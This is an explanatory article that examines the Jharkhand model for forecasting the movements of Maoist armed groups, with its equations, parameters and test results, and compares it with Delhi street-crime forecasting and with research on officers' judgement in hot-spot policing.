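# Predictive policing of group movements: judging, acting on and overseeing location forecasts

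## What a forecast of a group's movements is

Predictive policing is the use of statistics to decide where, when or on whom police should concentrate before anyone reports a crime. Much of it consists of location forecasts, which are maps showing how likely an event is to happen, or a group of people is to be present, at each place within a stated period such as the next day. Commanders use these maps to choose where to send officers. Most location forecasts concern crimes, but a few concern the movements of particular people who are trying to stay hidden. The best-documented example of the latter is the model in *Movement of insurgent gangs* (Sriram, Gupta and Parikh, 2024), built from police records of armed groups in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India.

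### Places, persons and groups

The usual classification of these methods comes from a 2013 guide by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The guide sorts methods by whether they predict where and when crimes will occur, who will offend, who will become a victim, or who committed a crime that has already happened. Jillian Snider, who summarises the guide in the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026), adds that the last type is closer to detective work than to forecasting, and that in practice the methods fell into two broad groups, one for places and one for people.

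A place-based forecast might mark the street blocks where burglaries are most likely next week, without naming anyone. A person-based forecast gives a named individual a score, such as the chance that they will take part in a shooting, and doesn't have to involve a map.

A forecast of where a particular group will be starts from known suspects, as a person-based forecast does, and produces a map, so it fits neither family well. Police therefore suspect the group but search a place and everyone who lives there.

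### Why a group is harder to forecast than a crime

Burglaries are usually reported, with a victim and an address, but a dozen armed people camping in a forest leave no such record. Sriram and colleagues explain that police in Jharkhand typically learn where a group is when they run into it by chance, or when investigators later link it to a killing, arson, bombing or extortion. Each dated record of a group's location is a sighting, and sightings are rare. The first 20 sightings of one group, called gang A in the paper, stretched over 500 days, with gaps that were often longer than 20 days and sometimes longer than 50.

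Police knew where gang A was on about one day in 25. On the other days it was somewhere within a range of more than 5,500 square kilometres, and there is no record of where. These gaps are easy to misread, because a month without sightings in a forest may only mean that nobody looked, whereas a month without burglary reports from a neighbourhood is some evidence that few burglaries happened there. Biologists who model animal movements face a related problem, but they can often solve it by fitting animals with tracking collars.

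The group also reacts to police. Sriram and colleagues describe groups that keep moving to avoid capture, prefer dense forest away from police camps, and may spread into new territory in response to police action. Burglars react to police too, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a burglary map combines the slowly changing habits of many people who do not coordinate. Informants' reports in the Jharkhand police diaries describe parties of 12 to 20 people under a named leader, and a party of that size can leave a valley overnight.

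A forecast of a group's movements also differs from a crime map in its purpose. Officers sent to a burglary hot spot succeed if no burglaries happen. Sriram and colleagues argue that prevention is not enough for the police they worked with, whose ultimate goal is to catch the offenders, and that attacks are too spread out over time to predict well. A movement forecast succeeds when officers make contact with the group. Because both sides are armed, that contact can become an "encounter", the Indian police term for an armed clash with suspects, which is often fatal. Failure is also harder to interpret than it is for a crime map. A party that searches a forest and finds no one cannot tell whether the forecast was wrong, the group left an hour earlier, or the searchers walked past it.

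### Reading the map

A common way to turn a list of past locations into a probability map is kernel density estimation. The analyst places a smooth hill of probability on each past location, highest at the location itself and sloping away in every direction, then adds the hills together and scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The map shows a higher probability in areas where many past locations lie close together.

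The width of the hills affects where the map peaks. If two sightings are 10 kilometres apart and each hill has a spread (standard deviation) of 2 kilometres, the map shows two separate peaks, one at each sighting. With a spread of 6 kilometres, the hills merge and the highest point lies midway between the sightings, 5 kilometres from anywhere police have recorded the group. Both maps are arithmetically correct, but they rest on different assumptions about how far a past sighting should count as evidence about its surroundings.

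How much trust a marked place deserves depends on the base rate and the number of false alarms. The base rate is how common the predicted thing is before anyone consults a forecast. A false alarm is a place marked as likely where the group or event turns out not to be. The Jharkhand model divides a state of about 80,000 square kilometres into roughly 12,800 boxes of 2.5 by 2.5 kilometres, and it treats a group as being in one location on any given day. The base rate for a box is therefore about 1 in 12,800. Suppose a very good forecast makes one box fifty times likelier than that. The group will still be absent from that box 255 times out of 256. If a commander marks the hundred likeliest boxes, at least 99 of them will be false alarms, even if the group is in one of them.

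Such a forecast can still be useful, because searching a hundred boxes is far less work than searching 12,800. But it is weak evidence about any place it marks, and weaker still about any person there.

The consequences of a false alarm depend on what police do with the map. A patrol is a party of officers moving along a route or around an area to watch, be visible and respond if something happens. A combing operation, another Indian police term, is a systematic search of an area, often forest and villages together, by a large armed party. After a false alarm, a combing operation searches a place that a patrol would only pass through.

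### The Naxalite conflict and Jharkhand

The Naxalite or Maoist conflict is an armed struggle between communist groups and the Indian state. It is named after Naxalbari in West Bengal, where tribal peasants began seizing land from landlords in March 1967, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Red Corridor* (2026). Several of the groups merged in 2004 to form the Communist Party of India (Maoist). The rebels say they fight for indigenous tribes and the rural poor against state neglect and the loss of land. Manmohan Singh, as prime minister, called them the country's greatest internal security threat. The BBC's *After decades of bloodshed, is India winning its war against Maoists?* cites a count of nearly 12,000 deaths since 2000. At its peak the movement affected nearly 180 districts of central and eastern India, according to Choudhary's *Inside the final days of India’s Maoist insurgency*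 (2026). Jharkhand accounted for 27% of Maoist violence in 2023, the second-largest share after neighbouring Chhattisgarh. Jharkhand's police work alongside the Central Reserve Police Force, a federal force with camps across the state.

The government set a deadline of 31 March 2026 to end the insurgency. On 30 March the home minister, Amit Shah, told the lower house of parliament that India had become "Naxal-free" and that a formal announcement would follow, as Onmanorama (2026) reported. His figures in the same debate still included two affected districts, down from 126 in 2014, according to News On AIR's *HM Amit Shah lauds efforts to end naxalism in country* (2026). The India Foundation's *Naxal Tracker March 2026* (2026) was more cautious, noting that security forces were still recovering weapons and finding improvised bombs, which suggested a movement trying to survive.

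In Jharkhand the last stage came after the deadline. *Jharkhand’s Saranda forest declared Naxal-free after 30 years as Maoist bastion* (Ranjan, 2026) reports that state police declared the forest free of Maoists in August, after the four remaining active members surrendered. *झारखंड* (2026), a report in the Hindi daily Amar Ujala, counts only ten Naxalites with a bounty on them remaining in the state by mid-October. On 6 December Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that the number of affected districts was zero (IANS, *PM Modi's year-end card hails 'zero' Maoist-affected districts after 60-year wait*, 2026). "Affected" is an official category, so a few armed people could still remain in the forests when the count is zero.

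The groups in the Jharkhand records, which run from January 2019 to June 2022, have therefore largely gone, but much of the apparatus built to pursue them remains. Ranjan, in *Explained* (2026), expects a gradual withdrawal, with some camps and units turned over to ordinary policing and others kept in case the insurgency revives. A force that remains has even fewer sightings to learn from than were used to build the model.

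### From crime maps to group movements

Police marked crimes with pins on maps long before they had computers. Software made it easy to turn those points into a smooth surface called a kernel density map, which became a standard tool for finding hot spots, the small areas where a large share of crime occurs. The maps showed where crimes had occurred, and officers who used them assumed that the next month would look much the same.

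The phrase "predictive policing" came into wide use in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on forecasting crime. According to Snider, the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded seven agencies to develop predictive models in 2009, and in 2011 it backed trials in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, with RAND as evaluator.

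Commercial software arrived at about the same time. The best-known product, PredPol, grew out of academic work in California that adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, so that each burglary temporarily raises the estimated probability of another nearby. PredPol marked 500-by-500-foot boxes for officers to visit during a shift. Los Angeles, its most prominent customer, dropped the software in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and ceased operating at the end of 2023, when SoundThinking, the firm behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, took on its engineers and parts of its business. By then critics had questioned the accuracy of its forecasts and their effect on the neighbourhoods it marked.

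The newer forecasts of group movements use some of the mathematics of crime mapping, but the directions officers get from them are much vaguer. An officer can walk across a PredPol box in a couple of minutes. A box in the Jharkhand model is about 270 times larger, and much of the ground is forest.

Research on the movements of offenders developed slowly and was mostly used for crime maps. Sriram and colleagues cite work that simulates many moving offenders to find where crimes will cluster, and a 2012 method by Porter and Reich that predicts the next crime in one offender's series. RAND's guide includes a case from Iraq on locating the places where bombers plant improvised explosives, which concerns insurgents but still forecasts an event. The Jharkhand model went further by combining past sightings with officers' knowledge to forecast where a group will be on days when it attacks nobody.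 One of its three authors is a senior police officer who deals with these groups, which helps explain the unusual access to police records but is also a reason for someone outside the force to test the model.

### Plans and working systems

Police already use systems that map crimes. *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (Ali) describes a platform connected to the force's live operations room, which Dubai Police demonstrated to a Gulf News reporter in November 2026. The platform recommends positions and routes for patrol cars and identifies places where fights or thefts recur so that commanders can send more patrols. It draws on about five years of operational data. The demonstration is good evidence that the system exists and runs, but the claims about its benefits come from the police. The demonstration did not involve following a particular group.

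Indian agencies do follow particular groups. The Press Information Bureau's official statement *Union Government's Comprehensive Strategy against Naxalism* (October 2025) lists location tracking, analysis of mobile data and call logs, drones, satellite images and "AI-based data analytics" among the tools in use. Most of these are monitoring tools. A phone trace or a drone picture shows where someone is or was, while a forecast estimates where they will be. The statement does not explain what the analytics calculate, so it does not show that Indian forces were forecasting movements.

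The plan that comes closest to such a system is from Chhattisgarh. An unnamed senior police officer outlined it in Deccan Chronicle's *Chhattisgarh To Use AI To Hasten End Of Maoism*, which appeared before the March 2026 deadline. The police would build a database of Maoists' hideouts, meeting points and frequent routes, along with their weapons, home villages, social media activity, relatives and acquaintances. AI would then analyse each person's working pattern and way of life, which the officer expected to help security forces act in real time. Hideouts and habitual routes are the kind of data a location forecast needs. But the software was still under development, and the database could equally serve as a searchable file without forecasting anything. Because it would cover relatives and acquaintances, it would also hold records on people whom nobody accuses of belonging to an armed group.

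The Hitavada's *C’garh’s new war doctrine* (2025) reports on a second Chhattisgarh document, a confidential 11-page police dossier that requires every district to keep a live database of surrendered Maoists, including biometric records, to stop them from returning under false identities. The stated purpose of this register is to identify people, and the requirement is not evidence that the districts have built it.

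Sriram and colleagues fitted the Jharkhand model to real police records and published its equations, which is far more than anyone has disclosed about the Chhattisgarh software. They describe the method as "amenable to easy adoption" because it formalises tactics that officers already use. That is an argument for adopting it, but it doesn't show that any commander has used the model's map to send out a patrol.

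## How sightings and police knowledge become a map

The Jharkhand model of Sriram, Gupta and Parikh produces two maps for each armed group each day and blends them into a single location forecast. The data map comes from sightings, and the expert map comes from officers' rules of thumb and from tips, which are informants' reports that a group is at or near a place. Past sightings determine only two of the model's numbers. The researchers chose the rest, mostly on police advice, and one of those choices determines whether the expert map supplies a tenth of the forecast or half of it.

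### What a sighting contributes

The records cover 1,305 days and contain 96 sightings: 51 of gang A, 25 of gang B and 20 of gang C. Police therefore knew where gang C was on about one day in 65.

Each sighting enters the formula as a day and a pair of coordinates, regardless of how police learned of it. A gun battle counts as much as an arson attack that investigators linked to the group weeks later, perhaps wrongly.

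Sightings also come from unusual days, when a group attacked someone or ran into police. The Jharkhand model extends a method that Porter and Reich (2012) developed in *Evaluating temporally weighted kernel density methods for predicting the next event location*. They took care to separate how often an offender commits crimes from where the crimes happen. They estimated only the locations, so their map shows where a crime will be if one occurs.

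The Jharkhand model uses similar records more ambitiously, to estimate where a group is on any day, including quiet ones. If a group attacks near roads and rests deep in the forest, a map built from its attacks will place it near roads too often. Nobody can measure this error from the police records, because they contain no locations for quiet days.

### The data map

The data map is a kernel density estimate in which recent sightings get taller hills than old ones. If police had seen a group every day, the probability at any place s on the next day would be

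data map(s) = w₁·K(s − s₁) + w₂·K(s − s₂) + … + wₙ·K(s − sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the past locations, K is the hill, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to one. The hill is a two-dimensional bell curve. At a distance of d kilometres from its centre its height is

K(d) = e^(−d²/2h²) ÷ (2πh²)

and the weight of a location that is a days old is proportional to e^(−a/θ). Two unknown numbers control the whole map: the width h and the memory θ. The sightings put h at about 8 kilometres and θ at about 280 days.

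The researchers describe the 8 kilometres as the radius to consider around a past location, but in a bell curve of this width only 39% of the probability lies within 8 kilometres of the centre, and 86% lies within 16. A commander who drew 8-kilometre circles around past sightings would leave out most of the forecast.

With a memory of 280 days, a sighting from 280 days ago counts 37% as much as one from today, and a sighting's weight halves about every 194 days. Suppose police have seen a group three times, 10, 100 and 300 days ago. Leaving aside the days in between, these sightings contribute 48%, 35% and 17% of the map. With a memory of 60 days, they would contribute 81%, 18% and less than 1%, and the map would be mostly a circle around the latest sighting.

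Porter and Reich tested many combinations of width and memory on 590 series of crimes in Baltimore County, Maryland, each attributed to a single offender. For break-ins, a width of about 600 metres and a memory of about 60 days gave the smallest median search area, meaning the ground officers would have to cover, starting with the likeliest places, before reaching the site of the next crime. The Jharkhand hills are 13 times as wide and the memory is nearly five times as long, which fits groups that roam over thousands of square kilometres and return to old territory after months away. The Baltimore results changed little across a broad range of settings, and giving every past crime equal weight did almost as well. If the same is true in Jharkhand, using a memory of 200 days instead of 280 would make little difference.

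The weights are shares of a fixed total, so they do not shrink when police stop seeing a group. After another year without a sighting, the three locations in the example would still contribute 48%, 35% and 17%. The formula makes no allowance for a group that has disbanded, moved to another state or been taken into custody, so the model would still map a most likely valley for it. This flaw was minor when the groups were active, but it matters more now. Ranjan reports police figures for Jharkhand of 113 Maoists arrested, 50 surrendered and 22 killed in armed clashes by 15 August 2026.

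Kernel density maps also treat space as uniform, ignoring land use, roads, rivers and barriers, and they can underestimate probabilities near the edge of the mapped area. Sriram, Sinha and Choudhary (2026) list both limits in *Predictive Hotspot Mapping for Data-driven Crime Prediction*, which uses the method for street crime in Delhi. The first limit is serious in hill country, where two places 5 kilometres apart on the map may be a day's walk apart because of a ridge between them. The second is also a problem because the Jharkhand grid stops at the state border, which the groups can cross.

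### Days without a sighting

The formula above assumes a location for every day, but police had one for gang A on only about 4% of days. Much of the mathematics in the Jharkhand study deals with the days with no recorded location.

Suppose police saw a group on Monday, did not see it on Tuesday, and want a forecast for Wednesday. With a long memory, the model should count Monday's and Tuesday's locations almost equally. It estimates Tuesday's location with the map that Monday's sighting would have produced for Tuesday, which is a hill of width 8 kilometres around Monday's location. The move from Tuesday to Wednesday adds another 8 kilometres of uncertainty. The squares of the two widths add up, giving a wider hill of √(8² + 8²), or 11.3 kilometres. Wednesday's map is about half the narrow hill, from Monday's sighting, and half the wide hill, from Tuesday's estimated location, both centred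 on Monday's location.

For longer gaps the model adds up every possible route from the forecast day back to a sighting, through one missing day, two missing days, and so on:

data map(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ·K(s − sᵢ; h) + Σₘ Σⱼ c(m, j)·K(s − sⱼ; √(m+1)·h)

The first sum covers days with a sighting, and its hills keep their original width h. In the second sum, c(m, j) is the total weight of all routes that pass through m missing days before ending at sighting j. A route through three missing days doubles the width to 16 kilometres, and a route through eight missing days triples it to 24 kilometres.

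Under this formula, most of the data map can lie in hills wider than the headline figure of 8 kilometres. The weights are spread over all past days, so if sightings are spread evenly and only 4% of days have one, the narrow hills hold only about 4% of the data map. The rest lies in hills at least 11 kilometres wide, and often much wider. Each step of a route also leads further back in time, so long routes tend to end at the oldest sightings, which therefore keep more influence than a memory of 280 days would suggest.

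The model makes two simplifications when it fills gaps. First, it estimates a group's location on a missing day only from earlier sightings. If police find the group on Wednesday, the estimate for Tuesday doesn't change, even though the sighting is strong evidence of where the group was that day. Second, the model treats a day when officers searched a valley and found nobody as missing, just like a day when nobody looked. An unsuccessful search therefore doesn't lower the estimated probability that the group is in the valley.

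A simpler option, used by Porter and Reich, is to ignore the missing days and rescale the weights of the actual sightings so that they add up to one. Sriram, Gupta and Parikh object that such a model is inconsistent when there are gaps in the sightings. Its forecast for the day after tomorrow should equal the average of the forecasts police would make tomorrow, taken over all the places where they might see the group in the meantime, but it doesn't.

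They also compared the two versions on artificial data. They simulated 500 days of movement with a known width and memory, chose 40% of the days at random to make the record incomplete, and tried to recover the width and memory with each formula. The full formula recovered them, but the simple one did poorly. This is good evidence that the full formula recovers them better when groups move as the model assumes. The evidence is weaker for Jharkhand, because the simulated movements came from the model itself and the simulated record had far fewer gaps than the real one.

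### How the sightings set the width and the memory

The researchers updated their estimates of both numbers with each sighting, using a method called a particle filter. The procedure starts with a large set of candidate pairs, such as a width of 5 kilometres with a memory of 100 days, and treats them all as equally plausible. When police see a group, the computer calculates how much probability each pair's map had assigned to the group's true location. It raises or lowers each pair's weight accordingly, then draws a new set of candidates in proportion to the weights. The candidates don't change on days without a sighting.

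The figures of 8 kilometres and 280 days are averages over the candidates left after the last sighting. The range around both narrowed as sightings accumulated but is still wide, according to the study. The same two figures apply to all three groups, but more than half of the sightings are of gang A, so the estimates mostly describe that gang. A group that moves in shorter or longer stages would get hills of the wrong width.

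Officers' opinions don't affect these two estimates. The update sets the expert map aside before passing the candidates to the next day, so a run of bad tips can distort the current day's forecast but not what the model has learned from sightings.

### The expert map, rule by rule

The expert map turns the way officers already reason about these groups into five steps:

1. Mark every place where forest density is at least 50%.
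2. Remove places within 3 kilometres of a camp of the Central Reserve Police Force.
3. Of what remains, keep only places inside the area formed by the group's last three sightings, extended by 10 kilometres on every side.
4. If there is a tip no more than ten days old, also mark everything within 10 kilometres of the place it names.
5. Give each place one point if it passes the first three steps and one more for each tip that covers it, then divide by the total so that the map adds up to one.

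With at most two tips on a day, a place can score 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the map is coarse, with large blocks of equal probability.

"Forest density" here means the share of land classified as forest within 30 kilometres of a place. The researchers chose that distance after police told them how far the groups travel. A circle of that radius covers about 2,800 square kilometres, nearly the size of an average Jharkhand district. Because the measure covers the whole circle, a village in a clearing in a well-wooded region can pass the forest test when a dense wood surrounded by farmland fails it.

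The 50% threshold is also hard to meet. The Forest Survey of India's *India State of Forest Report 2023 (Volume 2)* puts forest cover at 29.8% of the state, and only one of the 24 districts, Latehar, is above 50%. Even the Saranda forest division, which is 84% forest, covers only a third of the area of a 30-kilometre circle. Chatra, West Singhbhum and Hazaribagh districts each have between 46% and 49% forest cover, so a small difference in what counts as forest could move large parts of them across the threshold.

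The researchers made their own forest map instead of using the official one. They marked sample points as forest or open land on 14 satellite images and fitted a classifier to each image. The classifiers labelled 90 to 95% of the sample points correctly, but they were trained on those same points, so accuracy elsewhere is probably somewhat lower. Scattered mistakes largely cancel out over a 30-kilometre circle, but a consistent mistake, such as counting orchards as forest, would bias the estimate of forest cover.

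The rule about camps depends on an up-to-date list of camps, because each new camp removes about 28 square kilometres from the map and each closure can add the same area back.

**Recent sightings.** The last three sightings form a triangle on the map. If its sides are 20 kilometres long, the extended area covers about 1,090 square kilometres before the forest and camp rules reduce it. The rule doesn't limit how old the sightings can be. Gang C's sightings were on average 65 days apart, so its last three would typically span more than four months. A group can cross the state in far less time.

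The estimated memory also casts some doubt on this rule. Police tend to look at the last three sightings, but a memory of 280 days covers about eleven sightings of gang A. The researchers conclude that police should look further back than the last few locations.

A tip marks land whether or not that land passes the other rules, so the circle around it can include open farmland, a market town, or ground beside a police camp. This makes some sense, because an informant's report is useful precisely when a group is somewhere officers would not expect. But inside the circle, the formula no longer applies the features meant to separate a hideout from an inhabited place. It also gives all tips equal weight. A reliable informant's report from this morning and a nine-day-old rumour each add one point, and a tip stops counting on the eleventh day.

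### Blending the maps, and what one tip does

The final forecast is a weighted average:

final map = (1 − p) × data map + p × expert map

The credibility weight p is the share of the forecast that comes from the expert map. It is 0.5 on days when there is a usable tip and 0.1 when there is none. On the study's sample maps, the likeliest 500 square kilometres for each group are red and the next 500 are yellow. In the study's tests, gang A was within those 1,000 square kilometres in 33 of 48 cases. The colours show only rank, so the likeliest 500 square kilometres are red even on a day when their estimated probability is little higher than that of their surroundings.

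This illustrative calculation uses the published rules to show the effect of a single tip, and is not a result from the study. On the last day in the records, the expert map's highest-scoring land for gang A covered 962 square kilometres. The example assumes that this land is the whole expert map and that every part of it scores one point. An informant then names a place, and the circle of 10-kilometre radius around it, which covers 314 square kilometres, lies entirely outside that land.

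The marked area grows to 962 + 314 = 1,276 square kilometres. The circle receives 314 ÷ 1,276, or about 25%, of the expert map. Because p is now 0.5, this is about 12% of the final forecast. Any past sightings nearby would add to this through the data map. If the circle had fallen entirely inside the 962 square kilometres, its land would have scored two points and received about 25% of the final forecast.

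| Share of the final forecast | No tip | Tip outside the marked land | Tip inside the marked land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data map | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Expert map, inside the tip circle | – | 12% | 25% |
| Expert map, other marked land | 10% | 38% | 25% |

When the tip falls outside, the original 962 square kilometres gain more than the circle does. Their share from the expert map rises from 10% to 38%, although the informant said nothing about them. This happens because p applies to the whole expert map, so a tip about one valley gives the forest, camp and recent-sightings rules five times as much weight everywhere and reduces the influence of past sightings by almost half. It's hard to see a good reason for this, since a report from one village does not make officers' general rules more accurate. Giving tips their own weight would avoid the problem.

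A tip circle can also contain many people. Jharkhand's average density in the 2011 census was 414 people per square kilometre, according to the Forest Survey of India, so a circle at that density would contain about 130,000 people. For West Singhbhum, the district that includes Saranda, villageinfo.in's *West Singhbhum District, Jharkhand*, an unofficial compilation of census data, gives 208 people per square kilometre, or about 65,000 in a circle. Police would search only part of the circle, but someone has to choose that part, and the expert map doesn't help with the choice unless the circle overlaps other marked land.

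After each sighting, the model also calculates whether the expert map or the data map had assigned more probability to the true location. A force can use this comparison to check its officers' rules. But p goes back to 0.5 or 0.1 the next day, however well the expert map has performed.

### Which numbers come from the sightings

An auditor who hears that a forecast is "data-driven" should ask which parts of it the data could have changed. The parts of the Jharkhand model that the data could and could not have changed are as follows.

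| Number | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the hills | about 8 km | Sightings |
| Memory | about 280 days | Sightings |
| Minimum forest density | 50% | Judgement |
| Radius for measuring forest density | 30 km | Judgement |
| Minimum distance from a federal police camp | 3 km | Judgement |
| Recent sightings used | 3 | Judgement |
| Margin around recent sightings | 10 km | Judgement |
| Maximum age of a tip | 10 days | Judgement |
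| Radius around a tip | 10 km | Judgement |
| Credibility weight with a tip | 0.5 | Judgement |
| Credibility weight without a tip | 0.1 | Judgement |

The bell shape of the hills and the steady decay of the weights are also choices, though conventional ones. Porter and Reich use the same shapes and expect other shapes to make little difference to the results.

It is reasonable to use judgement here, because ninety-six sightings are too few to estimate eleven numbers and officers who have pursued these groups for years know things that are in no record. The researchers openly call the expert map and the credibility weight subjective, and offer their values as a starting point based on the second author's discussions with officers deployed against the groups. They also report that small changes to the cut-offs and credibility weights do not drastically alter the results.

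That finding is less reassuring about any single day, because average performance over many days can stay the same while the marked land shifts from one valley to the next. Someone reviewing a particular search would still need the values police used that day, the tips and the list of camps.

The Delhi street-crime model shows how a force might estimate the credibility weight instead of choosing it. Patrol officers would use a phone app to mark places where they expect snatchings in the coming week. The model puts a hill on each mark, as it does for past crimes, and gives all the marks one shared weight. It estimates this weight together with a weight for each of the past 52 weeks, based on how well each predicts the latest week's crimes. The weight on officers' marks therefore falls automatically if the marks predict poorly.

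Sriram and colleagues have so far demonstrated the method only with simulated predictions, because Delhi police had no system for collecting officers' real ones. Delhi records street crimes at a few hundred locations a day, whereas the Jharkhand police had 96 sightings in three and a half years, only some of them on days with a fresh tip. A force with so few sightings could estimate its credibility weights only roughly, but even a rough estimate would show whether 0.5 is far too high.

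## How much officers' judgement adds, and how it can mislead

On days with a fresh tip, the expert map supplies half of the Jharkhand forecast. Sriram and colleagues tested whether the map improves the forecast by forecasting each sighting twice, once with the map and once from past sightings alone, and comparing both forecasts with the group's recorded location. The map helped slightly more often than it hurt.

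### The comparison in Jharkhand

The test covers 87 sightings, because the expert map cannot start until police have seen a group three times. For each one, the researchers measured the search area, the ground police would have had to cover before reaching the group. Their published percentages correspond to these numbers of sightings:

| Group | Sightings tested | Smaller search area with the expert map | Same | Larger |
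|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 28 (58%) | 2 | 18 |
| B | 22 | 13 (59%) | 1 | 8 |
| C | 17 | 6 (35%) | 3 | 8 |

Across all three groups, the expert map made the search area smaller 47 times and larger 34 times. If the map were useless, chance would produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five. The counts also give a reduction of 10 square kilometres the same weight as one of 1,000, and the study does not give the average reduction.

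The officers' contribution looks better on a second measure, how close searchers would get to the group. For each share of the map that police might search, the researchers calculated the distance from the group to the nearest marked place, then combined these distances into one score. The expert map improved this score for 73% of gang A's sightings, 68% of gang B's and 76% of gang C's. In total, it improved the score for 63 of 87 sightings, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But a map with widely scattered marks will often have one near the group, wherever the group is, so part of the gain may come from the scattering itself. The researchers do not report whether randomly chosen patches of land would have done as well.

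Sriram and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the expert map, which is based on officers' rules, did poorly on both measures when they used it without past sightings. One likely reason is that the map gives zero probability to all land outside the marked area. When a group turns up there, the map gives no order for searching the rest of the state, and the study's formula counts the whole of Jharkhand as the search area.

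The published results also combine days with a fresh tip and days without one, so readers cannot tell whether the gain comes from the tips or from the rules about forests, camps and recent sightings.

The comparison uses only days on which police learned where a group was, so it mostly leaves out tips that failed. Suppose police act on twenty tips and five are right. Those five can produce sightings close to the places the informants named, and the expert map scores well on them. The other fifteen lead to searches that find no one, so they don't lower the map's score. Sriram and colleagues write that most encounters happen by chance, which suggests that this effect is limited, but they do not report how many sightings began with a tip.

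### A test in Delhi with tips that were always true

The Delhi street-crime study by Sriram and colleagues has far more data. It covers snatchings and robberies reported to the police emergency number between October 2019 and March 2021. Delhi police consider these calls a better measure of street crime than formal complaints, because fewer than 15% of the calls lead to one. The researchers had 45,935 crimes after removing duplicates and calls they could not map. They divided the city into 36,263 cells of about 200 by 200 metres and made forecasts for 25 successive weeks, with a separate map for each four-hour period of the day.

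Without officers' input, the 20% of the city's area that the forecast rated most likely to have crime contained, on average, 75 to 80% of the following week's crimes. A simpler forecast based only on the previous week's crimes in the same period of the day captured 50 to 61%. A year of crime records is therefore enough to predict much of where street crime will happen in Delhi, which leaves officers less to add.

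To measure what officers' predictions could add, the researchers simulated them. They took the crimes that happened in the forecast week, picked a share at random, and moved each to a random point within a fixed distance of its true location. They then gave these points to the model as if officers had marked them in advance.

The accuracy score in this experiment comes from a curve. The researchers ranked the cells from likeliest to least likely and plotted the share of crimes reached against the share of the city covered. The score is the area under that curve. A random ranking would score about 0.5, and a perfect score would be close to 1. The model scored 0.909 without tips, and these are its average scores with them:

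| Share of coming crimes known | Within 100 m | Within 500 m | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.917 | 0.916 | 0.904 |
| 20% | 0.920 | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| 30% | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.920 |
| 50% | 0.948 | 0.942 | 0.925 |

Even officers who knew half of the coming crimes to within 100 metres would raise the score only from 0.909 to 0.948. Police told the researchers that their information in a typical week is at the low end of the tested ranges, both in the share of crimes it covers and in its distance from them. This suggests a gain of 0.008, shown at the top left of the table. The researchers equate that gain to correctly predicting about eight to ten more crimes a week out of 500 to 600. Officers would have to predict 50 to 60 crimes correctly to achieve it, because past records had already marked most of those places. The police estimate of their own accuracy is also only an impression,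 since nobody had compared officers' predictions with later crimes.

Knowing the locations of 10% of crimes to within a kilometre made the forecast slightly worse, probably because the hills that the model places on each point are narrow. In the last week of the data, their width averaged about 60 metres from east to west and 100 metres from north to south, so a tip that is 700 metres off puts a hill on the wrong streets. The Jharkhand model avoids this problem by marking everything within 10 kilometres of a tip, but this includes a great deal of land where the group is not.

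Small differences in the table may be noise. The scores without tips match, in every period, those the researchers give elsewhere for the week of 21 March 2021, so the experiment appears to cover only that week. Between midnight and 4 am, tips on 20% of crimes even scored better when they were accurate to 500 metres than to 100 metres.

A more serious flaw in using the experiment as a guide to real tips is that every simulated tip came from a crime that did happen. Some tips were imprecise, but none was false, out of date or made out of spite. The scores therefore show the value of true information, and they probably overstate the value of the true and false reports that police receive.

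False tips would weaken true ones in two ways. The officers' marks split a shared weight equally, so if half of them are false, half of that weight goes to places without a crime, and each true mark counts half as much as it would without the false ones. The model can lower the shared weight when marks predict badly, but this also reduces the influence of officers whose marks are good.

Another test used a rule of thumb that required no knowledge of future crimes. The researchers assumed an officer would name metro stations, famous temples, markets and flyovers, which Delhi police regard as prone to street crime. Adding these places lowered the average score from 0.909 to 0.906. The rule had some basis, since the model had already marked 171 of the city's 191 metro stations as hot spots for one evening period. But the past crimes contained the same information in more detail, and only about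 1% of crimes happened within 100 metres of one of the named places.

### Officers' guesses against crime records

Officers' real choices have also compared badly with crime records. *Evidence-Based vs. Experience-Based Targeting of Crime and Harm Hotspots in Northern Ireland* (Macbeth, 2015) examined areas that front-line officers had drawn on a computer map for extra patrols. A later article on the same subject, *Place-based Statistical Versus Clinical Predictions of Crime Hot Spots and Harm Locations* (Macbeth and Ariel, 2019), uses "clinical" to mean based on professional judgement.

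The officers in Macbeth's thesis drew 79 areas in 2014. These contained 18.6% of the region's street segments (stretches of street between two junctions) and 30.8% of its recorded crime and antisocial behaviour. Macbeth then used the records to identify 263 segments with unusually many incidents, which made up 1.4% of all segments but accounted for 39.1% of incidents. The officers' areas included 99 of the 263, about twice as many as a random choice of the same number of segments would have caught, so the officers had some knowledge of where incidents were concentrated. But their areas also included thousands of segments that were not among the 263.

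The comparison was somewhat unfair to the officers, because Macbeth identified the hot spots from the same year's crimes, which the officers could not have known when they drew their areas. This advantage was probably modest, because the numbers of incidents on each segment in 2013 and 2014 were closely correlated (0.84). A larger problem is that the officers were often not trying to predict where most crime would happen. Their areas usually lasted about four weeks, but Macbeth compared them with a whole year of incidents. Some areas concerned road accidents, drugs or the security situation, and only one was for violence. Police were also under pressure to divide resources equally between Nationalist and Unionist communities. The results show that these areas were an inefficient guide to crime over the year, but they do not show that officers cannot predict crime.

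Macbeth also reviews earlier studies that asked people where crime was high. In Philadelphia, officers who knew the city better were no more accurate about which parts were dangerous. Another study found that officers located burglary hot spots more accurately than hot spots for other crimes, perhaps because burglary was a priority and they visited the scenes. In London, a group of police officers, council staff and others who worked on reducing crime missed the main robbery hot spot and all of the burglary hot spots. They marked one location because a member of the group had been a victim of crime there and had told the others.

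In a field trial by Mohler (2015), patrols that followed an earthquake-aftershock model, the type behind PredPol, reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed crime analysts' predictions had no statistically significant effect. The analysts' predictions may still have helped a little, because a trial can miss a small effect. The analysts were also forecasting common crimes, for which the model had plenty of data.

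These studies are a good reason to doubt an officer who claims to be a better guide to a city's hot spots than its crime records. They are weaker evidence about Jharkhand, where the records contain one sighting of gang C every two months, so the officers' judgement is being compared with a much poorer map.

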